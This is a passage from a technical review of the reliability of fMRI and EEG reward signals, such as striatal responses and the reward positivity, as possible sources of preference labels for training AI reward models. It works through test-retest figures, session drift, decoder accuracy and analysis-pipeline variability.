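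The incentive delay data from Demidenko and colleagues allow a similar check. Two rounds minutes apart in the same visit had median ICCs of 0.11 in the youngest group and 0.18 in the others. If the rounds differed only by independent noise, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict ICCs of 0.20 and 0.31 for two-round averages compared across visits. The actual figures were 0.15 and 0.21. Most of the unreliability was therefore present within a single visit, and the gap of one to three years between visits added little. Demidenko and colleagues also warn that comparing random halves of one round overstates reliability, because the statistical model makes estimates within a round depend on one another.

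The evidence on mood is weaker than it looks. Mattoni and colleagues fitted three predictors to between 18 and 24 rounds per person. In an ordinary regression, three predictors unrelated to the scans would explain 13 to 18% of the variation just by fitting noise. Their models explained an average of 12% across the four people, two tasks and two brain measures, and the highest of those 16 results, 31%, is not remarkable either. The comparison is approximate because their models were not quite ordinary regressions. The happy memory had no significant effect on the brain response across the sample, although anticipation responses rose slightly in most participants.

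With four people and about 11 sessions each, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from zero to roughly 0.73, so the estimate is almost useless for describing people in general. The four were also educated young adults who may resemble one another, which alone would lower the ICC.

Better evidence for real change comes from a study that used an emotion task rather than a reward task. In *A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses*, Flournoy, Bryce and colleagues (2024) scanned 30 people every month for a year. Mattoni and colleagues report that the retest ICCs approached zero even though the task consistently activated the same brain areas, and that the fluctuations followed mood, sleep and stress.

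Chase, Fournier and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Dynamic Fluctuations across Time when Examining fMRI Test-Retest Reliability*, scanned 37 healthy adults twice, about a week apart, during a guessing game for rewards, as part of a depression project called EMBARC. In the first session, the ventral striatum responded to prediction errors, the gap between the outcome and what the person expected. In the second session, this response was much weaker, and the striatum responded to the expectation of reward instead. People whose prediction-error response fell most tended to show the largest rise in the expectation response. Standard theories of learning predict that the response will move from the reward to the cue in this way once the cue reliably predicts a reward. The striatal ICCs were very low, but random noise would not produce this pattern of change between sessions.

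Both explanations seem partly right. People's responses change with learning and probably with mood, but noise within the session looks like the larger problem for the differences and graded responses that serve as value signals.

### Higher figures

*Test–retest reliability of evoked BOLD signals from a cognitive–emotive fMRI test battery* (Plichta, Schwarz and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known favourable result. The study scanned 25 healthy young adults twice, about two weeks apart. On some trials a fast enough response won two euros, and on control trials it earned only written feedback. The difference in ventral striatum response between the two kinds of trial had an ICC of 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the hemisphere and the version of the ICC. Low reliability is therefore not inevitable, even for a difference score from only ten trials of each kind.

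The researchers recorded each person's sleep, coffee and cigarettes before the first scan and asked them to arrive for the second in a similar state, which may have raised the reliability. Chance may also have contributed, since the confidence intervals run from about 0.2 to 0.8. The ICCs were above 0.8 among the 15 women, but 0.17 and 0.30 among the ten men. Nobody has a good explanation for such a gap, and it can easily arise by chance in groups this small.

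The same experiment shows that head movement can make a brain response look more reliable than it is. In a task with emotional faces, the amygdala's ICC was between about zero and 0.16, but it rose above 0.40 when Plichta and colleagues left out the correction for head movement. People moved their heads in much the same way both times they did the task, so the scans partly measured a stable habit of movement. This may also be why stricter correction lowered the ICCs in the 240 analyses.

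*Test-retest reliability of functional MRI food receipt, anticipated receipt, and picture tasks* (Yokum, Bohon and colleagues, 2021) reports ICCs of 0.44 and 0.48 for the left and right nucleus accumbens when 60 teenagers won money in a coin game, in two scans taken two to three years apart. These ICCs must describe the average of both scans, because some of the published confidence limits are below −1, which is impossible for a single-scan ICC when there are only two scans. For one scan, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.28 and 0.32. For anticipating a win, the published values are 0.16 and 0.06, or 0.09 and 0.03 for one scan.

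In another of their tasks, which comes closer to measuring personal preference, 109 teenagers rated 129 pictures of food and then, in the scanner, saw the ones they found most and least appetising. Each teenager had four scans, a year apart. In five regions that often respond to food, the difference between liked and disliked foods had an average ICC of 0.15 for all four scans combined, which implies about 0.04 for a single scan. The response to tasting a milkshake was no more reliable. A signal tied to each person's own ratings was therefore no more reliable than one tied to money.

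### Patterns and models instead of regional averages

All these figures describe the average response in a region or at a point. Philip Kragel and colleagues replied to Elliott and colleagues in 2021 that fMRI can be much more reliable when researchers measure a pattern across many regions. Each part of the brain gets a weight, and the weighted responses are combined into one score, which partly cancels noise that differs from place to place. The argument matters here because decoders usually measure patterns too.

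Mattoni and colleagues compared each Night Owls scan with a "brain reward signature" that other researchers had previously derived and validated, and scored the scan by the correlation between the two maps. In the card game, this score had a retest ICC of about 0.35, compared with at most 0.15 for the striatum. In the incentive delay task, the score's ICC was no higher than 0.15.

Within a round, the signature was at least as noisy as the striatum. Its split-half reliabilities were 0.58 and 0.45, slightly below those of the striatum, although it reached its plateau with about 20 reward trials instead of 25. Its higher ICC in the card game must therefore come mostly from larger stable differences between the four participants. These differences don't help a labeller, whether they are in how the participants respond to reward or in anatomy that makes one person's brain fit the template better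 than another's.

Pattern scores can also hide weak components, because parts of a region may be unreliable even when the region's multivariate reliability is high (*Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest*). This is a serious limitation for a neuroscientist who wants to know what each part does, but a developer who uses only the final score can mostly ignore it.

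A different remedy is to model what the striatum computes. In *Bayesian deconvolution for computational cognitive modeling of fMRI data*, Howlett, Harlé and colleagues (2025) scanned 51 adults with anxiety or depression twice, about ten weeks apart. They assumed that the striatum responds to the gap between the money at stake and the stake a person has come to expect from recent trials. The strength of this response had an ICC of 0.47, compared with 0.13 for the usual difference between gain and no-gain cues. But two thirds of the participants had received therapy between the scans. Among the 18 who had only waited, the advantage almost disappeared, with ICCs of 0.31 and 0.29.

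### What carries over to labels

None of these ICCs measures item reliability, so they do not show how well striatal responses rank one person's options. Most of these tasks could not measure that anyway, because they have too few distinct items. For example, every three-dollar cue is the same item. The stable group maps do not show it either, because they rank locations in the brain, not options.

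Some of the data permit a rough estimate of how well a single pair of responses can be told apart. In the study by Plichta and colleagues, the average difference between win and control cues was 0.96 to 1.43 times its standard deviation across people. With an ICC near 0.6, about 40% of the variance in that difference was error. If all of this error was noise from individual trials, comparing one win cue with one control cue, instead of ten with ten, would multiply the error variance by ten. For a person chosen at random, the win cue would then evoke the larger response 67 to 75% of the time. The true figure would be higher if some of the error lasted for the whole session, since single trials would then be less noisy. But this accuracy is for telling two euros from nothing, and most pairs of answers to a prompt differ much less obviously in value. The Night Owls data are public, so researchers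 could check the estimate directly by comparing single reward trials with single neutral ones.

Variation between sessions can also make labels wrong. The scores in these studies are differences between conditions within a session, so a shift that raised every response equally would not affect them. A change in such a score is a change in the gap between the better and the worse option, which subtracting the session's average cannot correct. Suppose that a good draft evokes a response one unit larger than a bad one on average, and that this gap varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of one unit. On about 16% of evenings the gap would be negative, and every label for that pair would be reversed, however many times the person read the drafts that evening. Mattoni and colleagues describe their participants' reward responses as highly variable across sessions, but for the reasons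 above, it is unclear how much of that variation is a real change in the gap.

The order of presentation is a further source of error. Howlett and colleagues found that each dollar at stake on the current trial raised the striatal signal by 0.022%, while each dollar on the previous trial lowered it by 0.030%. On these figures, a five-dollar cue that follows another five-dollar cue evokes a smaller response than a one-dollar cue that follows a cue for nothing. They interpret this as a comparison with expectation. The slow dip that follows many BOLD responses could explain part of the effect, since their main model leaves it out, although they report that the finding held with other response shapes. Whatever the cause, a good answer that followed an excellent one would score lower than a mediocre answer that followed a poor one, unless the developer corrected for the order.

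Learning could cause more lasting errors. In Chase and colleagues' study, participants' striatal response shifted within a single session from surprise at the outcome towards expectation of it. Annotators work for weeks on outputs from the same system. If their responses shift in the same way, a good answer will evoke a progressively weaker response as they come to expect good answers, even though their opinion of it stays the same. A decoder trained on the first week's recordings would then mislabel later ones.

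## Repeated EEG recordings of the response to reward

An EEG gambling game of 60 trials takes only five to seven minutes, so a laboratory can easily record the same people again. The results are much like those from fMRI. People's ranking is consistent between recordings when they are ranked by their response to wins or by their response to losses. It is inconsistent when they are ranked by the difference between the two responses, called the reward positivity, which is the part that carries information about value.

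### Five assessments in two hours

Boere, Hammerstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Examining sources of variability in repeated testing of the reward positivity*, recorded EEG from 26 adults five times in about two hours. Each time, participants played 100 rounds of a game in which they chose between two coloured squares. One square won on 60% of rounds and the other on 10%, so participants could learn which was better and still see plenty of losses. The responses to wins and to losses each had an ICC of 0.92, but the difference between them had an ICC of 0.52.

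These figures are ICC(2,k) values, which measure the reliability of the average of all five assessments. A single assessment is less reliable, at about 0.70 for wins or losses and 0.18 for the difference, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The paper's variance components also give 0.18 for the difference. The standard deviation was 1.27 microvolts for stable differences between people and 2.68 for all other variation, and 1.27² / (1.27² + 2.68²) is 0.18.

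Reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.52 can be consistent under the formula for difference scores, (r − c) / (1 − c). If r is 0.92 and people's responses to wins and losses have a correlation, c, of about 0.83, the difference has a reliability of 0.52. Such a correlation is plausible because, for example, a person with a thin skull will show large voltages after any feedback.

Subtraction does not always reduce reliability this much. In the same sessions, Boere and colleagues measured the P300, a response to rare events, as the difference between responses to rare and common circles on a screen. Its ICC was 0.91. The P300 was almost as noisy as the reward positivity, with a residual standard deviation of 2.34 microvolts, but it varied nearly three times as much between people. The low ICC of the reward positivity is therefore due in large part to people having similar responses. This similarity is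 not a problem for labelling, which requires only that the noise be small compared with the difference between responses to a win and a loss.

### The same game eight weeks later

Amir, Holbrook and colleagues (2023), in *The psychometric properties and clinical utility of neural measures of reward processing*, measured that gap in a much larger sample. They had 279 women, with an average age of 45, play the two-doors game with 30 wins and 30 losses, and obtained usable repeat recordings from 187 of them eight weeks later. They calculated reliability under classical test theory, which treats all error as one quantity, and under generalizability theory, which handles unequal numbers of usable trials better.

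| Reliability | Wins | Losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first session, classical | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Within the first session, generalizability | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Within the second session, classical | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Within the second session, generalizability | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Correlation between sessions | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

The two theories give almost the same reliabilities for responses to wins and losses, and their reliabilities for the difference between those responses are closer than they look. Responses to wins and losses correlated at 0.90 in the first session. At that correlation, the formula gives a difference reliability of 0.40 when the component reliability is 0.94, and 0.30 when it is 0.93.

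The last row bears on whether low retest reliability comes from noise or from real change, which the fMRI studies left open. The difference correlated with itself at 0.37 over eight weeks, about as well as its consistency within a session would allow if nothing had changed. Most of the unreliability was therefore already present within one short game. Amir and colleagues suggest that the reward positivity may vary with passing depressive symptoms. The confidence interval, 0.24 to 0.49, is compatible with some real change, but noise is enough to explain the result. Levinson, Speed and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability of the electrocortical response to gains and losses*, found much the same in 59 students tested a week apart. The difference had an internal consistency of 0.28 in the first session and 0.38 in the second, and Amir and colleagues give its retest correlation as 0.27.

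The reward positivity is robust at the group level. In Amir and colleagues' first session, wins evoked a response averaging 1.77 microvolts larger than losses did, a difference more than ten standard errors from zero, and the effect reappeared eight weeks later. But the difference had a standard deviation of 2.82 microvolts across the women. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the women responded more strongly to losing money than to winning it, even after 30 trials of each.

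### fMRI and EEG in the same children

In *Internal Consistency of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Electroencephalography Measures of Reward*, Luking, Nelson and colleagues (2017) compared fMRI and EEG in 177 girls aged 8 to 14. Each girl played the doors game once in a scanner and once wearing an EEG cap. The table gives the split-half reliabilities.

| Measure | Wins | Losses | Difference |
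|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Left ventral striatum | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Right ventral striatum | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

EEG was more consistent for wins and losses taken separately, but for the difference between them it was no more consistent than fMRI of the ventral striatum. The prefrontal figure of 0.02 is probably a poor estimate, because the same measure had a reliability of 0.44 in the first half of the game and 0.13 in the second. Luking and colleagues suggest that the girls may have become less engaged.

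They also tried regression instead of subtraction, predicting each girl's response to wins from her response to losses and keeping the part that was not predicted. Reliability rose to 0.50 for EEG and 0.48 for the striatum. However, the regression line is fitted across people, so this method ranks people more reliably but would not help a developer compare two outputs for one reader.

The EEG difference and the right striatal difference correlated at only 0.15. Dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities raises this to about 0.44, so the two techniques may partly measure the same response. Both measures are too noisy for either to be a useful check on the other in a single child.

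### How many trials an average needs

Published estimates of the number of trials needed seem encouragingly low. Levinson and colleagues reached a reliability of 0.70 within 10 to 20 trials. Amir and colleagues needed 9 to 11 trials to reach 0.80 within a session, and 24 wins and 27 losses in each session for a stable comparison between sessions. *On the number of trials needed for a stable feedback-related negativity* (2011) recommends 20 trials for healthy young adults and 50 for older people.

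The trial counts from Levinson and Amir apply to wins or losses separately, and measuring the difference between them reliably takes far more trials. In Amir and colleagues' first session, 30 trials of each kind gave the difference a reliability of 0.27 to 0.38. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take roughly 200 to 320 trials of each kind, or between seven and eleven runs of the game. That would only make the difference reliable for ranking people.

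For labels, a more useful measure is how often one win can be told from one loss. In Amir and colleagues' data, a woman's response to the same kind of feedback varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 8 microvolts. The difference between one win and one loss therefore has a standard deviation of about 11.5 microvolts, but averages only 1.77. If the noise is roughly normal, the win evokes the larger response in only 56% of pairs. Averaging about 20 wins and 20 losses would raise this to 75%, and reaching 90% would take about 70 of each.

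Experimenters can average EEG readings over many trials because the green arrows that signal a reward are interchangeable, but a label for one AI output has to come from one reading, or at most a few.

The 56% figure is based on the average voltage at one electrode in one short window. Decoders combine many electrodes and time points and can do much better. *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG* (2021) reports accuracies of around 90% for single error-related potentials when the calibration data came from the same day. But a decoder depends on the signal keeping the form it had during calibration.

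### Drift during and between sessions

EEG signals change for reasons unrelated to the task. *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Cecotti, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviews the causes. During a session, the gel under the electrodes dries and the skin sweats, which alters the electrical contact. Fatigue strengthens slow brain rhythms and weakens the signal relative to the noise. Between sessions, the cap sits in a slightly different place, and the wearer has slept better or worse. Practice also makes initially widespread activity more focused. A decoder gives each electrode a fixed weight, so when the cap moves, the weights no longer match the parts of the scalp they were calculated for.

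Some of the changes affect the response to reward itself. In Boere and colleagues' study, the reward positivity was 1.67 microvolts smaller in the last assessment than in the first, although the trend across all five narrowly missed statistical significance. They suggest that it shrank because wins became less surprising as people learned the game. Over the same two hours, the P300 grew by about 0.65 microvolts per assessment, so a decoder that relied on both responses would have inputs that changed in opposite directions.

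Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, compared how much EEG recordings varied with the day and with what a person was thinking. Two volunteers silently recalled the same sentences repeatedly over eight days. On a correlation-based measure, recordings of the same sentence made close together had a similarity of 21.7%. Similarity fell to 21.5% when only the sentence changed and to 18.3% when only the day changed, so different sentences recorded close together were more alike than the same sentence recorded on different days. The paper reports the same pattern on a second measure, but on that measure different sentences recorded close together were less alike than recordings from different days. With only two volunteers, the finding is suggestive at best.

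Drift can also make a decoder seem more accurate than it is. Recordings made minutes apart resemble one another, and *AESSI* (2026), a study of a silent-speech device worn around the ears, warns that this resemblance can inflate accuracy within a session. If trials of one kind come close together, a decoder can score well by detecting when a recording was made. In *Balancing noise reduction and neural signature preservation in EEG biometrics*, a program identified people from their EEG with 97% accuracy within a session but only 34% in a different one. The program may similarly have benefited from the resemblance within a session, and had probably learned features of the session, such as cap position, along with features of the person.

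Preference labelling could easily create the same problem. If a developer collects labels over an afternoon while moving to better and better versions of a model, the better answers come later, when the electrode gel is drier and the reader is more tired. A decoder could then learn to reward signs of a long session. Showing the versions in random order would prevent this, and testing the decoder on a separate day would reveal it.

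### Decoders on a later day

Recent studies that test decoders on another day mostly find a moderate loss of accuracy. In *Decoding real-world visual scenes from alpha and gamma band flicker evoked oscillations*, a decoder identified which of two scenes a person was viewing. Its median accuracy fell from 93.4% within a session to 81.7% across days (chance was 50%), so the error rate nearly tripled. The study of stroke patients also found that error-related potentials were significantly harder to detect with calibration data from another day, though accuracy stayed above chance.

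The loss of accuracy between sessions varies greatly from person to person. In *An EEG dataset for handwriting imagery decoding of Chinese character strokes*, 21 people imagined writing one of five strokes. Decoding accuracy in a different session averaged 63%, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy for one of the best participants fell only from 86.5% to 82%, while accuracy for the weakest never exceeded 40% across sessions. Accuracy within a session correlated at 0.83 with accuracy across sessions, so a developer could screen annotators on the first day and keep those whose signals decode well, but the reward model would then learn only those people's preferences.

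Engineers can recover part of the loss by adapting the decoder. *Single-channel gamma burst dynamics and adaptive deep learning*, a study of movement decoding from one electrode, reports an accuracy of 71% in a new session without adaptation. Statistically aligning the new data with the old raised accuracy to 78%, and calibrating on a few labelled examples raised it to 81%. The choice of data for re-centring the signal also matters. *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (2026) compared re-centring based on recordings from the task with re-centring based on recordings made while the person looked at a fixation mark. For detecting the start of a movement, the probability of scoring a true case above a false one was 0.55 with the first method and 0.87 with the second, which was also much more stable from day to day.

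Some decoders evidently still work despite ordinary drift, even without adaptation. *When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* (2026) tested unadapted decoders on nine people without adding any artificial disturbance. Accuracy was 73.5% in a later session on the same day and 76.1% across days. Adaptation brought no reliable gain in either case, though a sample of nine could easily miss a small benefit.

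All these decoders had an objective target, such as the scene on the screen or the stroke a person was told to imagine, so experimenters could get correct calibration labels whenever they needed them. For a preference decoder, the labels would have to be stated judgements. Re-centring on a fixation mark needs no labels, but any calibration that uses labelled examples would require the annotator to start each day by entering judgements with button presses.

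## Effect sizes and the influence of the analyst

Hundreds of fMRI experiments, with different people, scanners and rewards, have found responses to value in the ventral striatum and the vmPFC. This is robust evidence of where in the brain an average effect appears. But a reward label depends on how large the effect is, which small samples and flexible analysis can both exaggerate.

### Location without size

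Bartra and colleagues pooled 206 studies with 3,857 participants. They took the coordinates where each study's response to value peaked, marked every point within 10 millimetres of a peak, and counted how many studies marked each point. They scattered the peaks at random 5,000 times to learn how much overlap chance would produce. Of the 200 studies that reported responses rising with value, 42% had a peak near one point in the left striatum and 23.5% had one near a point in the vmPFC. In total, 72.5% had a peak somewhere in the striatum and 56% had one somewhere in the vmPFC. Responses that fell as value rose appeared in these regions much less often. The researchers excluded analyses that had searched only a chosen region, because these would have found peaks wherever people expected them.

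*Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter definition of value, including only studies with a bidding task in which bidding honestly is the best strategy. This left 24 studies and 731 participants. Responses rose with the bid in six clusters. The largest was in the vmPFC, where 17 of the 24 studies had a peak. Only five studies contributed to the cluster in the left ventral striatum, and four to the one in the right. The vmPFC therefore seems more consistent than the ventral striatum when value means what one person would pay for one item.

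In eight of these studies, people bid outside the scanner, and analysts compared the bids with scans taken separately. The vmPFC was the only region whose activity tracked the bids both in these studies and in those where people bid during the scan. This is mildly encouraging for labelling because it suggests the signal can appear when nobody asks for a valuation. But eight studies are too few to establish this, as Newton-Fenner and colleagues acknowledge.

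Neither meta-analysis measures the strength of the response. Bartra and colleagues explain that their statistic describes how densely peaks cluster, not how much the BOLD signal changes, and a very weak effect can produce a dense cluster. Suppose that in everybody, value accounts for 1% of the trial-to-trial variance in a region's response, a correlation (r) of 0.1. With 150 trials, the standard error of one person's correlation is about 0.08. Averaging over 17 people, the median sample size in Bartra and colleagues' collection, reduces this to 0.02. The average is then five standard errors above zero, so study after study would find a peak in the same place. Yet comparing one response to each of two options would identify the more valuable option only 53% of the time, by the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

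### Small correlations between people

Researchers who measure effect sizes often test whether people with stronger brain responses also differ in some other way. *Great Expectations* (Nielson, Keren and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that recorded people's brain responses to reward and then followed their symptoms of depression. The response correlated with later changes in symptoms at −0.10 for fMRI of the striatum and −0.18 for the reward positivity, an EEG signal. Both correlations are probably overstated, because the researchers took the strongest result from each study.

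They also calculated how well the reward positivity separates depressed people from healthy ones. Given one person of each kind, it would identify the depressed one 61% of the time, compared with 90% for a two-question screening form. The form has an advantage because clinicians also diagnose depression from what people report. Stated preferences have a similar advantage over brain-derived labels whenever the labels are judged against stated preferences.

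In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three datasets covering about 50,000 people to correlate the thickness of the cortex and its resting-state connectivity (how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together while a person lies idle) with traits such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. Among the 3,928 children with the cleanest scans, the median correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.01, about what chance alone would produce in a sample of this size. The strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a separate sample was 0.16. Correlations between 86 measures of brain responses to tasks from the Human Connectome Project and 39 measures of behaviour had much the same distribution.

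Smaller studies had reported correlations above 0.2. With 25 people, roughly the usual sample size, the 99% confidence interval extends 0.52 either side of the true value, so two laboratories can reach opposite conclusions by chance. In a small sample, only a greatly exaggerated correlation can pass a strict statistical test, so making the test stricter makes the correlations that pass less accurate. A developer could make the same mistake with a single annotator. In a pilot with 25 outputs and hundreds of candidate brain locations, the best location would appear to follow the annotator's ratings closely even if none did.

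These weak correlations describe differences between people, so they don't count directly against brain-derived labels. Marek and colleagues exempt within-person studies, which they list among the approaches with larger effects. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from many regions can replicate without thousands of participants. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that a study's design matters as well as its size. The reply from Spisak and colleagues is relevant to decoders, which also combine many signals, but it too concerns predicting traits across people.

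Longer scans are another possible remedy. The three datasets contained 6, 20 and 60 minutes of resting-state scanning per person, and the reliability of connectivity was 0.39, 0.48 and 0.79 respectively. When Marek and colleagues compared samples of 900 people from each, the strongest 1% of correlations with cognitive ability exceeded 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12. Longer scanning may have helped, but the comparison cannot show by how much, because with 900 people chance alone would put 1% of correlations above about 0.09. Longer scans also improve the measurement of something stable, such as a person's connectivity, whereas a reader's first reaction to a draft is brief, so a longer scan would not capture more of it.

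### What unreliability does to a correlation

Spearman's attenuation formula gives the observed correlation as the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Mattoni and colleagues show how this affects sample size with an example. They assume that the true correlation between a brain measure and a behavioural measure is 0.30, that the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.80, and that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% significance level.

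| Reliability of the fMRI measure | Observed correlation | People needed, as published | People needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 53 | about 133 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 361 | about 361 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 1,087 | about 1,087 |

The published figure of 53 must be a mistake, since detecting a correlation of 0.30 would take about 85 people even if both measures were perfectly reliable. A sample of 53 is right for a correlation of 0.375, which is 0.30 divided by 0.80, so 0.30 was probably divided by 0.80 when it should have been multiplied. The required sample therefore grows about eightfold, rather than twentyfold, as reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.10. For small correlations, halving the reliability roughly doubles the number of people needed.

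The same arithmetic applies to one person judging many outputs, with item reliability in place of between-person reliability. Suppose item reliability is 0.80 for the person's ratings and 0.10 for their brain response, and the true correlation between the two is 0.30. A developer would then need about 1,087 outputs to show that the response follows the ratings at all, which would take six hours of scanning at 20 seconds per output. Marek and colleagues put the cost of MRI at about $1,000 an hour, so the developer would spend about $6,000 before having any evidence that labels from this person's brain response were better than random.

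### Seventy analyses of the same scans

Turning a brain recording into a score takes many processing steps, and researchers disagree about most of them. They also disagree about which conditions to compare. Nielson and colleagues reviewed fMRI studies of depression and reward and found 69 different combinations of task and comparison, 54 of them used only once. The label "reward anticipation" covered comparisons with a neutral cue, with a possible loss and with baseline activity.

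Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much analysts' choices affect results. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people, who had accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses by their usual methods and answer yes or no to each. No two teams processed the data the same way.

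Most teams (84.3%) confirmed the hypothesis that, in one of the two groups of participants, the vmPFC response would fall as the possible loss grew. Only 5.7% confirmed each of three other hypotheses, and between 21.4% and 37.1% confirmed each of the remaining five. One of those five predicted that the vmPFC response would rise with the possible gain, which is the kind of signal a reward label would rely on, and 37.1% of teams confirmed it. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is half.

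Researchers in the field overestimated the share of positive answers. In prediction markets on the results, traders from the analysis teams put it at 60% on average and other traders put it at 69%, but the actual share was under a third.

The yes-or-no answers make the disagreement look worse than it was, because a yes depended on a threshold. Each team mapped the strength of the effect across the whole brain before deciding which parts were significant. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps, with average within-group correlations of 0.44 to 0.85. Teams with nearly the same map still gave opposite answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. But applying the same threshold and region definitions to every map left about as much variation in the answers as before, so differences between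 the maps also contributed to the disagreement.

Labels need no significance threshold, so disagreement over thresholds would not affect them, but errors in the statistical model would. Seven of the 64 usable maps of the response to gains were nearly the reverse of the majority's. Four of the teams that produced them had not separated the effect of the gain from the effect of doing the task. Activity in the value regions tends to move in the opposite direction to general task activity, so these teams' results had the wrong sign. Labels computed this way would favour the worse option. A decoder trained on stated choices would learn to reverse the sign, but a developer who assumed that a larger response meant a better answer might never notice the error.

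### The same question for EEG

In the EEGManyPipelines project, 168 teams tested the same eight hypotheses on EEG recordings from 33 people doing a memory task (*The EEGManyPipelines Dataset*). *Open-source Software and Pipelines for Generalizable and Reproducible EEG Analysis* (2026) reports that the teams' methods varied widely and that this caused their results to vary. The task did not involve reward, so the project is more informative about EEG analysis in general than about value signals.

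*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a similar study of the light-based technique, found more agreement. It compared 38 analyses, and at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about average responses. Agreement was not always a sign of accuracy, though, because most teams rejected hypotheses that the organisers expected to be true when the earlier evidence was weak or inconsistent.

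These projects compared conclusions about groups, whereas a developer needs to know whether the label for a single recording would change. *Same Brain, Different Prediction* (2026) tests this by passing each raw EEG trial through 128 defensible preprocessing pipelines, keeping the decoder fixed, and checking whether the prediction stays the same. The six datasets include imagined movements, sleep stages and emotions, and the paper concludes that the choice of preprocessing makes decoding less reliable. Even if the scores from two pipelines correlated at 0.8 across outputs, the pipelines would order about one pair of outputs in five differently, producing conflicting labels.

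### What a fixed pipeline settles

A developer can avoid these conflicts by using one fixed pipeline, so that the same recording always produces the same label. But any error in the pipeline will then recur in every label, and a reward model will learn the error as if it were a preference.

Repeating the recordings would not necessarily expose the problem, because a model's scores might be very repeatable even if they reflected general task activity rather than value. Similarly, the most reliable analyses of the incentive delay task partly measured vision and movement. Comparing results from many pipelines (a multiverse analysis) is a better but still limited check. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses maps from 55 of the 70 teams, notes that the approach assumes every pipeline is correct. If the pipelines agree, the result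 does not depend on the choices that differ between them, but they could all share a mistake.

Checking whether a pipeline is right requires an outside standard. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend simulated data, where the correct answer is known, and tests of how well a pipeline predicts new data. For a value signal, the obvious new data are the person's future choices. The developer must also keep the choices used to select a pipeline separate from those used to test it. If 128 pipelines contained no information about a person's preferences and their errors were independent, the best of them would still match about 63 of 100 choices by luck. Real pipelines have overlapping errors, so the best score would usually be lower, but the selected pipeline would still match only about 50 of 100 new choices.

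## Predicting one person's choices from brain data

The most direct way to test a brain-derived label is to record a person's brain responses to several options and then see which they choose. Most of these experiments have used snacks and household goods. The recordings typically predict 56% to 61% of an individual's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Some published figures are much higher, but most of them are for easier prediction tasks.

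### Twenty goods and 190 pairs

In 2011, Ifat Levy and colleagues published an experiment that comes unusually close to preference labelling. Twelve people first watched the outcomes of 128 small lotteries in an fMRI scanner. The researchers identified the parts of each person's striatum and medial prefrontal cortex that responded more to wins than to losses. The participants then looked at pictures of 20 goods: DVDs, books, posters, CDs, stationery and lottery tickets with prizes of up to $30. Each picture appeared 12 times over about 45 minutes. One of those times, participants had to choose between the good and a sum of money, which kept them alert. The researchers excluded these trials and averaged the other 11 responses to each good.

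Participants did not know that they would later choose between the goods. Outside the scanner, they chose from each of the 190 possible pairs twice. They received the good they had picked on one randomly selected trial, which gave them a reason to choose honestly. They reversed 9.3% of their choices the second time. Tastes varied widely. Excluding the lotteries, the correlation between two people's rankings of the goods averaged only 0.1.

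Levy and colleagues ranked the goods by the size of each person's brain response and predicted that the person would choose the higher-ranked good in each pair. The prefrontal ranking correctly predicted 56% of choices and the striatal ranking 55%. A control ranking, based on a visual area at the back of the brain, predicted 50%. The prefrontal result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Accuracy was 83% for the goods ranked furthest apart. But each person had only one such pair, so this figure comes from 12 pairs and 24 choices. If each pair counts once, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%.

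### Separating noisy choices from noisy measurements

A ranking discards the size of the difference between two responses. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the data with a model that takes that size into account. The model resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

It starts from the assumption that a good's value to a person fluctuates from moment to moment around an average. Comparing two goods adds further noise. The person picks whichever good comes out higher on that occasion. If the two sources of fluctuation together have a standard deviation of 1 (the "choice noise"), then

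P(A beats B) = Φ(D)

where D is the difference between the average values of A and B, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When D is 1, A wins 84% of the time.

The scanner does not measure D directly. It measures a brain response that rises with value but also contains error. Webb and colleagues therefore replaced D with two terms:

P(A beats B) = Φ(g·B − e)

Here B is the difference between the average brain responses to the two goods, g converts brain units into value, and e is the measurement error for that pair.

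The repeated choices let the model separate e from choice noise. Choice noise varies between the two choices from a pair, but e stays the same because both predictions use the same brain recordings. Suppose the poster evoked a larger response than the CD. If the person chose the CD both times, the model attributes the mismatch mainly to e. If the person chose each item once, the model attributes the reversal to choice noise.

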